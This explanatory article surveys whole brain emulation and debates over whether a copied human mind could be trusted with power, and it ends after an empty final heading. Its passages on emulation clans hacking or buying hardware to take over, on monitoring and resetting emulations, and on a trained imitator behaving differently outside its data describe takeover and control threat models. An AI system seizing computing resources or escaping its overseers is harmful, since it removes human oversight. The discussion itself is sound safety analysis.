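# Whole brain emulation: copying one human mind into a machine, and whether the copy could be trusted with power

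## What whole brain emulation is and how it differs from building an AI from scratch

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way to make a thinking machine by copying an existing mind. Engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model on a computer. A good enough copy would have the person's memories and skills and want much the same things. Nobody has yet done this for a human or any other mammal. The idea comes up in debates about advanced AI because such a machine would have a human character from the start. Some writers think that makes it safer to trust with power, while others answer that humans have a poor record with power.

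*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave the idea its standard form. The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what the project would need. The goal is a model of a particular brain, faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as that brain. The running copy is called an "emulation" (also an "upload" or "em"), and the biological person is called the "original".

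### Simulation and emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. An emulator for an old games console lets a modern laptop play the console's games by reproducing, step by step, what its processor and memory did. It does not reproduce the electrical currents in the chips, because the games do not depend on that level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. A simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal chain of causes behind them, at some suitable level of description.

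They give a formal version too. Take a system with an internal state x, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule f that depends on the inputs I, and which produces outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if the same inputs give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if its internal state also changes by the same rule, once the states of the two systems are matched one to one. No brain model could meet this standard strictly, because chaotic systems diverge after the smallest difference in their starting states, and the brain very probably contains chaotic dynamics. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that met this standard would say things the original person might well have said, but it would not predict what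 that person will actually say.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. A true emulation would recall the event from the memory trace in the copied brain, or report that it has no such memory. The two differ because a diary holds far less information than it would take to work out which brain wrote it.

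This part of the definition is the important one for trust. A mimic is reliable only in situations similar to those in its data, and anyone thinking of giving a copy real authority wants to know how it will act in situations the original never met. Some writers use a looser definition. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines an emulation as a program that behaves "truly as a human", even over long timescales. A good enough mimic could pass that test for years, but its record would still give less reason to expect the same conduct in new circumstances.

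Matching causes is also a matter of degree. Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on several scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the presence of plasticity (the changes in connections by which a brain learns). They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. A model that meets their minimum is a candidate emulation, but its fidelity to the original must be measured separately.

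Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success. At one level, the model shows the full range of behaviour typical of the species, but its mind is not that of any particular person. At the next, it resembles the original's brain more than any other brain and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. At a higher level still, in the limiting case, people who knew the original could not tell the two apart. The middle standard is weaker than it sounds, because a copy could be closer to one woman than to anyone else alive and still lack some of her patience.

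### From a brain to a running program

The usual proposal has four steps.

1. Preserve: technicians fix the brain chemically so that its structure stays as it was.
2. Scan: they cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each one finely enough to show single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.
3. Translate: software traces the neurons through the images to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and modellers use it, along with recordings from living brains, to build a working model.
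4. Run: a computer steps the model forward in time while a real or simulated body supplies its senses and carries out its movements.

The slicing destroys the brain, so with this method the original person dies before the copy runs. The emulation also needs the body in the last step. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the social consequences of emulation, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) expected that an emulation cut off from the world would go mad or attempt suicide, though he thought even crude fingers, eyes or ears might be enough to prevent this. So far researchers have complete synapse-level maps only for small animals such as the fruit fly.

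None of the steps requires a theory of how the brain as a whole produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a team would need a database of the brain's parts and the rules for how each part affects its neighbours, plus enough understanding to know which data matter and to test the result. Intelligence would emerge from the parts even if the team could not explain how. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if they know the language it is written in.

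Whole brain emulation rests on the assumption that somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions there is a level below which finer events make no functional difference to larger ones. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

If the makers copied a brain without understanding how it works, they could not learn the copy's motives by reading its code. Most of what they knew about its character would come from the life of the person they had scanned.

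### Three routes to a thinking machine

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares emulation with two other routes. De novo AI is designed or trained without copying any individual brain. Neuromorphic AI lies between emulation and de novo AI, because its builders borrow some of the brain's working principles but do not copy a person.

| | Emulation | Neuromorphic AI | De novo AI |
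|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its abilities | One person's brain, with its skills and memories | Mechanisms borrowed from brains in general, plus training | Algorithms that people design, plus training on very large datasets |
| Source of its goals | The original's own motives and values | Its builders' choices and its training; human motives do not come with the borrowed parts | Its developers' choices and its training |
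| What people know about the mind before it runs | One person's history, and what psychology has learned about people | Little, since the mind has no past | The design and the data; its character shows only in testing |
| How far anyone understands it | The parts and their local rules, much less the whole | The borrowed parts, as far as running them requires | The training method well, what the system has learned only partly |
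| Descent | One person | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular, though today's large models learn from very many people's writing |

Eth reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, ranked neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of the three because it would be messier than a clean design, and so harder to align, and would lack the compassion and other human values that an emulation might inherit. Alignment Forum's *Neuromorphic AI* gives the same two reasons. Eth illustrates this with a J-shaped curve in which expected safety falls a little as a machine comes to resemble a human brain, then climbs steeply close to a full copy. Eth drew the curve from judgement, without data. Eth reads Bostrom as leaning towards de novo AI over emulation, but Eth prefers emulation first. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, treats emulation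 as a means of building other AI safely.

De novo AI has changed since Eth wrote. Eth pictured programmers devising algorithms for intelligence and then facing the "Herculean task" of defining fairness or happiness in terms a machine could use. Today's large models instead emerged from a "vast corpus of human-generated data" (*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so they absorb a great deal about human values without anyone writing those values down. They also lack most of the clean design that was supposed to make de novo AI easier to check. The old contrast between a human mind and an alien one now exaggerates the difference. An emulation is still distinct because it derives from a single person and copies the processes that produce human behavior, while a large model learns from the data people have produced.

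Several current and imagined projects look like emulation but fail that test. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The model would learn from measurements of brains rather than rebuild one brain synapse by synapse. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* proposes training AI models directly on recordings of brain activity. This would bring them closer to the processes behind human writing but would still not copy anybody.

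The hardest case is Emma, a fictional emulation in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025). Her makers set many of her parameters to averages across thousands of volunteers' brains. At first she barely functions, and it would be a stretch to say she has beliefs or desires. Averaging thousands of good people does not produce a good person, or at first a person at all, so any reassurance a copy offers depends on its being a copy of one particular person.

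### What running as software adds

An emulation would start with a human mind and then gain abilities that no human has, the largest being that it can be copied. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and training before doing productive work (Sotala 2012, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*), whereas a second copy of a trained emulation needs only the hardware to run on. The original and the copy are identical at the moment of copying, then diverge as their experiences differ.

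A copy can also start from a saved state, a stored snapshot of the emulation at some earlier moment. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how an employer could save an emulation regularly, find the snapshot taken when it was freshest and most able, start a new copy from that snapshot for each short job, and delete the copy when the job is done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks of under an hour, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived copies.

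Engineers could also edit an emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes, though Shulman expects most such experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill. An emulation would not age physically, and with backups it could survive any number of accidents. Hanson speaks of near immortality for those who can afford it, but he cautions that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience a mind might go mad in some way nobody has yet seen, or slowly lose the capacity to learn.

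Speed is the easiest of these to put into numbers:

subjective time = speed-up × clock time

In Sotala's example, an emulation runs 10 percent faster than a human brain, a speed-up of 1.1, so it lives through about 401 days in a 365-day year. Hanson's later estimates, which Eth cites, are far larger, at around 1,000 times human speed in general and perhaps a million times in some cases. Emulations could also run slower than humans. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans*, Hanson reckons that running a mind twice as fast would cost twice as much, so the cheapest emulations might run at a thousandth of human speed.

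### Why trust turns on behaviour

Whole brain emulation raises two old philosophical questions: whether the copy would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers thinks a good enough copy probably would be conscious, because he holds that consciousness depends on causal organisation and not on biological material. Biological theorists of consciousness reject that view. Chalmers is unsure whether the copy would be the same person, and philosophers are divided on the closely related case of teletransportation. In a 2009 survey, 38 percent leaned towards saying that the person survives and 31 percent towards saying that the person dies.

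We can ask whether to trust the copy with power without settling whether it is conscious or whether it is the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom note that emulating someone well enough to fill a human social role does not seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions. Hanson writes that a faithful copy "must act just as if it feels", and Shulman makes the same point about work, where emulations could replace people whether or not they have mental states. Consciousness matters a great deal to what people would owe an emulation, and identity matters to whether it could keep the original's house. But the danger of putting an emulation in command of an army depends on how it behaves, whatever the answers. Its own opinion on these questions could affect its behavior, and an examiner could test for that too. An emulation that regards deletion as no worse than forgetting an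 evening will accept risks that another would fight to avoid.

It would also be hard to predict how a copy of a decent person would behave. People have long experience of judging minds of this kind, but not in the position the copy would hold. It might run as ten thousand instances, live through years in a week, restart from last month's saved state after a bad decision, and outlive everyone who appointed it. The original person earned a good record while living one limited life, in one body and at ordinary speed, among people of roughly equal strength who could refuse that person's demands.

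## The case that a copied human is the safer route

People who favour emulation usually claim only that a copied human would be safer than a powerful machine whose goals nobody can be sure of. They argue that somebody will build machine intelligence anyway, so it should begin with a mind whose faults are familiar.

### A four-thousand-year head start

Salamon made this case in a talk on joint work with Shulman. The argument starts from a worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. An intelligent agent changes the world to suit its goals, a more intelligent one changes it more, and most large-scale changes would kill us. Even animals differ starkly in what they value, and machines could have a far wider range of goals. Salamon compares designing a powerful AI that would preserve human life to threading a needle.

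An emulation would have human goals from the start. Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI, and because people know roughly what to expect from them, much of the safety work could be done in advance. Salamon's conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* gives two examples: using psychology to help choose whom to copy, and using the theory of incentives to help design institutions that reward emulations for behaving well. Salamon also acknowledged that human values have downsides, which the talk illustrated with a slide of soldiers marching.

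The best-known example in the talk concerns an arms race. Competitors in a race are tempted to skip safety work, because whoever stops to do it may lose. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the next country. Salamon imagines an AI project with a lead of that length, which reaches emulation first and has enough hardware to run its researchers at a thousand times human speed:

subjective lead = speed-up × lead on the clock = 1,000 × 4 years = 4,000 years

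The leading team could spend those years designing careful safety measures before anyone caught up.

The result depends heavily on the speed-up. Salamon also mentions a hundredfold speed-up, which would give 400 years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) puts the limit for early emulations at about five times human speed, which turns a four-year lead into only 20 years. The calculation also assumes that the rivals have no emulations. Once they do, their engineers gain subjective years at the same rate, and the race resumes at a faster pace. The extra years help only with work that researchers can do by thinking or on a computer. To a researcher running a thousand times faster, a one-week laboratory experiment would seem to last 19 years.

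Salamon sees another benefit in speed. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky jokes that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months as computers improve. Emulations would think faster on faster computers, so the drop would stop from their point of view. They would also have more time to think for each unit of computing power, which would favour working out the theory of AI over building it by brute force. When less humanlike AI arrived, fast emulations could monitor it in large numbers.

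### A stage on the way to something else

Salamon does not expect a world of emulations to last. If human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so such a world leads either to AGI or to a permanent stop in research. The brain resembles "spaghetti code", which makes it hard to improve by design. But experimenters could try variations on many copies, keep those that worked, and copy them to all their hardware at once. Salamon warns that edited brains can quickly become inhuman. Competition could also erode human values if employers learned to engineer job skills without the traits that normally come with them.

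Power could also become concentrated. A single clan, all copies of one person, might take over by buying or hacking hardware, and then build an AI that destabilised the world further. A "Big Brother" could keep an emulation's goals fixed by reloading it from a saved state. Salamon thinks careful people could use this method for safety, testing and resetting emulations until their behaviour was predictable, though moral objections might prevent this.

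In her talk, Salamon describes four outcomes that would be permanent: human extinction, totalitarianism, an intelligence explosion (a runaway rise in machine ability as AI improves AI) that people control, and one that they fail to control. Both today's world and a world of emulations would eventually reach one of these, so she asks only whether going through emulation first improves the odds of a good outcome. She thinks it probably does.

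The usual view around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that published the talk, was that emulation before AGI would probably be good if the copy was faithful enough, the person was benevolent, and nobody misused the technology before that person's turn came. Those conditions are demanding. A team can at least partly test whether a copy is faithful, but it must rely on judgment to decide whether a person is benevolent, and it can prevent misuse only while nobody else can run a copy.

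### Wyeth's stronger claim

Salamon wants emulations to help build some other kind of AI safely. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, suggests that there may be no other kind that can be built safely. He offers what he calls an existence proof that a more intelligent agent can be aligned with a less intelligent one. Someone could scan a person's brain and run the copy faster than the original, and for some people the copy would still want nearly everything the original wants. Wyeth expects that he would stay loyal whether he was the original or the copy. He hypothesizes that this is essentially the only example of such alignment, and he splits the hypothesis into four claims.

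| Claim | Definition | Wyeth's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | Most emulations would feel some concern, however slight, for the person they were copied from | Confident that it is true |
| Strong upload sufficiency | An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, even acting purely as an agent of what the original wanted before the copying | Roughly true of some people but not all |
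| Weak upload necessity | It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless an emulation of that person lies at its core, openly or not | Has seen no other convincing plan |
| Strong upload necessity | No perfectly aligned successor is possible unless it is an emulation | A very strong claim, but reasonably plausible |

Even if only the weakest claim is true, the original would benefit a good deal. Wyeth thinks that if a copy of an ordinary woman came to rule the world, the copy would protect the original, improve her life, and try to stop any later, smarter version of itself from taking her apart for raw material. Almost any emulation could turn against its original if it were tortured, or if it were run 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane, but Wyeth regards these as avoidable mistakes.

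To support the necessity claims, Wyeth considers an AI that learns what a woman wants by watching what she does. To serve her well in situations she has never met, it has to predict her preferences across an enormous range of tasks, and its model of her grows more detailed until it is in effect emulating her. Parents and close friends seem to be counterexamples, since they care about people they are not copies of. Wyeth replies that parents also press their own values on their children and carry detailed mental models of them, and that close friends are close because each can simulate the other. These replies stretch the idea of emulation a long way. If any good mental model counts as a partial emulation, the necessity claim means little more than that an agent must understand a person to serve her. Wyeth accepts that a completely selfless altruist might be an exception, because a copy of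 a like-minded friend might serve the altruist just as well.

All four claims concern one person and one agent. Wyeth does not believe that "human values" are a single thing an AI could serve, and he aims only to align an agent with an individual, so his argument offers no direct assurance to anyone else. One commenter objected that a perfect copy of a manipulative politician or a religious zealot would be as dangerous as any rogue machine. Wyeth answered that the first group of emulations should number more than ten, and might eventually include everyone, so that the decent ones could band together against the rest as people do now. Safety would then depend on a balance among many copies rather than on the character of any one.

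### Copying by imitation

Wyeth's practical proposal is to use imitation learning rather than scan a brain. A program trains on records of what a person did in many situations and learns to predict what she will do next. He hopes that, with enough of the right data, the program will come to work the way her mind does, and so will behave like her in new situations too.

Wyeth takes seriously Yudkowsky's argument that playing a person is easier than predicting her. A program that plays her needs to produce only one thing she might plausibly say, while a program that predicts her has to work out how likely she is to say each possible thing. If it does this by running a model of her many times and counting the results, it needs far more computation than the model alone. Training for prediction may therefore produce something cleverer than the person. Yudkowsky pictures it as an alien actress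 who can perform the role perfectly. Such an actress might not keep behaving like the woman she plays once the situation changed.

Wyeth's answer is to make the prediction easier. If the data fully determined the woman's next action, predicting her would be no harder than playing her, and training would no longer favour a program that plays her part over one that simply simulates her. So the program also gets recordings from her brain and body. Very fresh recordings would let it read off a decision she had already made, so the trainers supply older and older ones as training goes on. They begin with a blank network rather than a large existing model, so a failed attempt is unlikely to be much smarter than she is. They also keep her in a carefully built environment so the program has to predict only her, not the world around her. Wyeth calls this the biggest obstacle and does not know how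 hard it would be.

The result might not be an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because imitation learning checks only outputs, not internal causes. Brain recordings narrow the gap, but a program could fit them all and still reason differently in situations the data do not cover. Wyeth concedes that imitation learning with very large networks is probably unsafe by default. A commenter pointed out that getting networks to behave well outside their training data is notoriously hard. Wyeth thinks progress on this problem is quick. His plan needs that progress, because it is a sketch that rests on an unfinished theory of generalisation.

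He also expects such copies to scale much worse than ordinary AI, so a developer who used them would fall behind one who did not. If governments paused the more dangerous kinds of AI research, emulated researchers could work on alignment at perhaps a hundred times the present speed. Without a pause, they would have to learn to improve themselves safely while racing against machines that improve more easily.

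### Why sooner might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research advances. They think emulation would broadly be safer if it came sooner, because computers would still be slow. The first emulations would then be few and would think slowly, and society would feel their effects gradually. If emulation came only after decades of hardware progress, the first success could be copied into a huge population of fast-thinking emulations almost at once.

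This is in tension with Salamon's example. A thousandfold speed-up gives the leading project its four thousand years, but it also makes the change sudden for everyone else. Slow computers give the world time to adjust, but they leave the leader with hardly any head start. A supporter of emulation can hope for a long head start or a gradual change, but not for both in full.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If modelling finished first, the first person scanned could fill the available hardware with copies of himself. But if a thousand people's scans were already in storage when modellers worked out the last rule for how neurons behave, a thousand different people could be emulated at about the same time, which would make Salamon's single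 clan less likely.

Eckersley and Sandberg connect the largest risk to computer security, because an emulation needs processor time to live and to multiply. They judge emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in that time, since a clan of copies can then grow only as fast as it can pay for computers, and other people can refuse to sell. If processor time is easy to steal, they judge emulation a likely source of geopolitical instability, since a clan that is good at hacking can run more copies of itself on stolen machines and set those copies to steal more. Anyone who broke into the right computer could also steal an emulated person.

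Their advice on secrecy also depends on computer security. If the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, publishing the methods and software would make emulation safer. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing them might make it more dangerous. They tentatively expect good security to be possible, so they recommend open research and free software.

### The machine that might arrive first

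Salamon reports that in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. A workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, nevertheless advised against speeding emulation up, mainly because doing so would probably bring machine superintelligence sooner. These opinions are compatible, because even if emulation would be good to have, pursuing it might be a bad idea if the work is likely to produce something else.

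If work on emulation produces something else first, it will most likely be neuromorphic, or brain-like, AI. Salamon acknowledged that the hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience needed for emulation would also speed up this kind of AI. In the argument for emulation, she was least sure whether anyone could make it come first.

Bostrom shares this concern and grants the supposed benefits of emulation only in part, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence*. People may understand how a normal human mind performs, but they know less about a modified one. Preserving a person's values might require a more exact copy than preserving enough skill to be economically useful, and humans are often not very nice anyway. It is also unclear whether emulation would slow the transition to superintelligence. A slower transition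 might help people keep control, but it would make competition among several powers more likely.

The point about values and usefulness is the most damaging of these because it implies that a project would probably have a copy it could sell, with customers already waiting, before it had one that could be trusted.

Bostrom adds that emulation would probably not remove the later transition to AI. It would put another dangerous transition in front of it. Let E be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, L the chance that the later arrival of AI does, and A the chance if AI comes first. Emulation first is safer only if

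E + (1 − E) × L < A

If A is 30 percent and E is 10 percent, for example, L has to be below about 22 percent for emulation to be the safer route. The emulations must therefore cut the danger from AI by more than a quarter. Bostrom thinks they might well reduce it, because they would already be fast and numerous when AI arrived, which would make the change less explosive, and they would be closer to the AI in ability than biological humans are. He thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear once the second is included.

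*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the strongest version of the neuromorphic objection. It accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful, even though power might corrupt it. But it argues that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would be harmful, because the project would have learned how to reproduce some of what makes brains intelligent without being able to reproduce a whole person. AI companies could take those partial results, and they are better placed than anyone to use them. Since emulation is very hard, most projects would stop in that range.

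A project might try to avoid this by keeping its work secret, but it would need many specialists over many years, and those who left would take their knowledge with them. It might try to copy the brain without understanding it, but in practice it would have to build and test partial models first. Or it might use machine learning to fill in what neuroscience could not explain. According to the essay, this would be especially bad for safety, because it is much easier to train a missing part to be useful than to be human. Each part filled in this way would make the machine more capable and give people less reason to think it shared the original's character.

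### Can a team copy the brain without learning its tricks?

Supporters reply that a team could copy a brain without learning how it thinks. At a workshop summarised by Wiley (2019) in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Sandberg discussed this with Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation. They concluded that emulation research would not necessarily reveal much that could help AI, because it depends more on low-level processes in neurons than on the brain's algorithms.

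There are good reasons to doubt even this modest claim. To check that a model of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, works, a team needs to know what a working hippocampus does. In the discussion of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the neuroscience and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that even the fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 video game Pong in real time by simulating a chip transistor by transistor. Copying every small part of a brain would take far too much computing power, so a practical emulation would also need some understanding of which parts matter and why.

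Koene himself has since recommended emulation research as a source of ideas for AI. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, argues that if larger computers alone do not produce AGI, its builders may need insights from the human brain, especially about how different regions combine their methods. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* likewise presents brain emulation as a way to study nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Supporters who promote emulation research as a source of ideas for AI can hardly dismiss the risk that it will be used that way.

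A better reply is to advance brain scanning ahead of neuron modelling. Byrnes (2023) argues in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* that a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what a brain has learned, much as the weights of a trained network do, and shows only a little about how the brain learned it. AI builders want the learning method, so they would gain little from the map. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be far more useful, since hundreds of small, specialised circuits there underlie hunger, social instincts and other drives. Byrnes thinks that understanding these circuits could help designers give an AI something like compassion. Mapping would then have some value for safety even if nobody ever ran an emulation.

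Mapping first would also improve emulation's chances in a race against brain-like AI. Byrnes expects people to understand the brain well enough to build such AI before they can emulate anyone. But if complete human wiring maps already existed by then, emulation might follow soon after. With very good secrecy and some luck, the world might get a few years with emulations but no brain-like AI. He lists several ways this could fail. For example, the wiring map leaves out chemical signals and other details that a copy may need. Builders of brain-like AI could fill any gap with an artificial part, but a team copying a person could not.

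In the exchange over the net-harmful essay, Byrnes defended brain mapping but agreed that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably do harm. The essay's author replied that its argument was not mainly about mapping, which would not produce an emulation on its own. Byrnes's defense is therefore a good reason to map brains but a much weaker reason to try to copy a person.

The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day, since neuroscience contributes little to current AI and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. If that is right, a modest programme would do little harm. The estimate is less informative about a project large enough to succeed, which is the kind the essay is about.

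### After AI has come first

The case for developing emulation first depended on timing, and by late 2026 the timing no longer supports it. AI built from scratch is already powerful and improving quickly. Saad (2025) calls progress towards detailed emulation of the human brain modest by comparison, and thinks such emulations may not be feasible for decades. Bostrom thought that promoting emulation made more sense if people expected emulation and AI to arrive close together, and few people now expect that. Supporters who still want emulation to come before superintelligent AI have to assume either that AI development will halt for a long time or that AI will help build the emulation.

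A halt would have to continue after the first emulations arrived, because they would still be competing against minds that were cheaper to improve. A commenter on Wyeth's proposal imagines one company that employs only faithful copies of humans, and a rival that builds minds able to hold a million items in working memory, compared with about seven for a person. Wyeth replies that the law could forbid such minds, or that emulations might learn to improve themselves at little extra cost. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that study existential risk, was more doubtful at the workshop that Wiley describes. He said that nobody could have done much to keep horses competitive with cars. He also worried that highly capable emulations might cease to be quite human if giving up part of their humanity brought some advantage.

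*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations could matter in the transition to advanced AI only under a global moratorium. Its estimates, which are guesses, are a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10 percent chance that world politics would then permit a moratorium, or 1 percent for both. Someone who thinks the public will demand a halt could reasonably choose a higher figure. The halt would also have to come before dangerous systems exist, but not so early that human scientists might need decades to finish the work alone.

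In her talk, Salamon also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI might build the emulation, which would then help build more advanced AI. An AI could trace neurons through the images, design the experiments and work out the rules by which synapses change, but the physical work on brain tissue would probably still take at least a year. People would also have to trust the AI to copy the person faithfully. They could compare the emulation with what friends remember of the original, or ask a separately trained AI to repeat the work, but both checks might miss a subtle change in the copy's loyalties. Supporters originally wanted a copied human so that nobody would have to trust an AI with uncertain goals with the future, but on this route they would have to trust such an AI before the copy existed.

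## The case that a copied human is still unsafe with great power

Roger Dearnaley thinks trusting an AI should come first anyway. In *3. Uploading*, part of a series of essays on AI and ethics, he argues that aligned AI is the only solution to the problem of uploading, and disagrees with writers who see uploading as the only solution to the alignment problem.

### Dearnaley's argument

The argument has four steps.

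1. Having human desires is different from serving other people's desires. A copy of a person would want comfort, safety and standing for itself.
2. Ordinary people behave tolerably because the law restrains them, and it can do so because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else.
3. Emulation removes that rough equality. Besides its speed, backups and duplicates, a copy might merge with its own recent duplicates and improve itself.
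4. So even a good person's copy would be unsafe with such abilities.

Dearnaley points out that Stalin had human desires and still served the people of Russia badly. Sharing human values doesn't make people safe for one another, which is why they need locks. By Dearnaley's standard, an aligned agent would have no selfish desires and would want to survive only to keep helping. Even devoted parents don't meet this standard, and he compares such an agent to an angel.

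Every judge, surgeon and babysitter is misaligned by that standard, yet people trust them daily with some power over others. The argument so far depends on what keeps imperfect people in check, and on whether a copy would escape it. Dearnaley mostly credits the law, but he also remarks that police in most places solve shockingly few crimes less serious than murder. If thieves usually get away with it and most people still don't steal, conscience must also restrain people, and a faithful copy would keep its conscience. People also depend on neighbours, employers and friends who will stop dealing with a cheat. A copy that could staff a company with duplicates of itself would depend on others much less.

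Dearnaley thinks someone very moral might become "a micromanaging prescriptive autocrat" with great power, though he does not claim that a kind person would turn into Stalin. He asks readers to imagine what many people would do with superhuman powers of persuasion, and expects bad results even from those who meant to use them only for good.

### Aligned AI first

Emulations would not be aligned with each other either, so Dearnaley expects them to race to improve themselves. Someone who uploaded early and reached an IQ of 1,000 would still be helpless against someone like Stalin who had reached 10,000. These numbers are only illustrative, since IQ has no clear meaning at that level. The winner could also use torture and thought police more effectively in a virtual world than any dictator can in the physical one.

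Dearnaley thinks minds whose IQs differ by more than a factor of two or three can share a society in practice only if a well-aligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, enforces the law. It would need to be at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation. Lawmakers could also forbid some of an emulation's special abilities, or allow them on conditions such as the loss of mental privacy. He thinks that without an aligned superintelligence, uploading is significantly more likely to end in disaster than AI would be without uploading.

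This shifts the problem of trust to whoever decides whose interests the enforcing AI will serve, and by the first step of Dearnaley's argument, those people are not aligned with everyone else. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it will confer, not whether it goes rogue. On that view, an obedient enforcer controlled by a few developers would create the kind of power gap that Dearnaley fears. Dearnaley's definition of alignment rules this out, because it requires an AI to aim for what is best for all the humans it serves. But such an AI is much harder to build than one that obeys its owner.

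A commenter on Dearnaley's essay proposed editing, monitoring and controlling an emulation if researchers got stuck on AI alignment while both uploading and rogue AI became possible. The commenter suggested that experimenters who could read and change every part of a human brain might produce something far more aligned than they could from a less familiar neural network. The commenter admitted that this would mean enslaving a humanlike mind, and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Dearnaley thinks it would be harder to give an emulation the morals of an angel than to build an AI that has them, and that every emulation would then have to agree to the treatment.

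### One person, one vote

Dearnaley still wants emulations to have rights. They would resent being slaves or second-class citizens as much as anyone would, and people who planned to become emulations would campaign for those rights while they were alive. But if every running copy had a full vote, whoever could afford the most hardware could win elections.

His rule is to count the original biological person. If the scan destroys the brain, the emulation inherits that person's vote. If the original survives, the original and all the copies share one vote, along with one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. He leaves open how they should divide it. With an equal split,

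each one's share of the vote = 1 ÷ (number of copies + 1)

so an original with 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, as would each copy.

Making all copies of a person share one vote would stop anyone from winning an election by copying themselves, but a thousand fast copies would still earn, persuade and write software as a thousand workers. The rule would also become harsher with time, since two copies that had lived apart for 50 subjective years might disagree about everything and still have to share a vote. It is even harder to see how copies could share other rights, such as the right not to be tortured, because half of that right would not protect anyone.

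Dearnaley bases the rule on the human instinct for fairness. Another commenter replied that slaves and mostly powerless people have often been the majority, and that even now no country lets everyone vote. Dearnaley answered that technology makes it more dangerous to keep a class of people oppressed, because a few skilled and angry people can do enormous damage. The commenter doubted that this would protect emulations, since whoever ran the computers could shut down the troublemakers or copy them less often.

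### Whoever owns the servers

In the discussion of Wyeth's plan for copying people by imitation, a commenter's main objection to a world of emulations was that people with power would abuse those without it. The commenter argued that big differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that uploading allows bigger differences than have ever existed. People who enjoy power over others could fill private servers with emulations and do whatever they liked to them without anyone outside knowing.

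A government could send inspectors to protect emulations on a private server, but the commenter thinks that even a government that began by defending their rights would drift towards the interests of those who could influence it. In the commenter's view, modern democracies are stable partly because citizens could feasibly overthrow the government, which these emulations could not do. The commenter would expect the same drift to harm biological people if governments had armies of autonomous drones.

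Wyeth found this sketch unconvincing. He thinks nobody can predict an emulation society in such detail, and that people would put a massive amount of work into planning once uploading looked practical. The early emulations could then shape the society's laws and culture. He acknowledged elsewhere that the precedents are not encouraging, since countries with laws against cruelty to animals also have factory farms. He suggested that surveillance might be easier among emulations, but that the suffering it would have to prevent could be far greater.

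Whoever owns the machine that runs an emulation could pause the copy, threaten to delete it, or torment a duplicate until it cooperated. If an emulated government minister ran on someone else's machine, the public would have to trust the owner as well as the minister, however good a person the engineers had scanned.

### Good values in unfamiliar conditions

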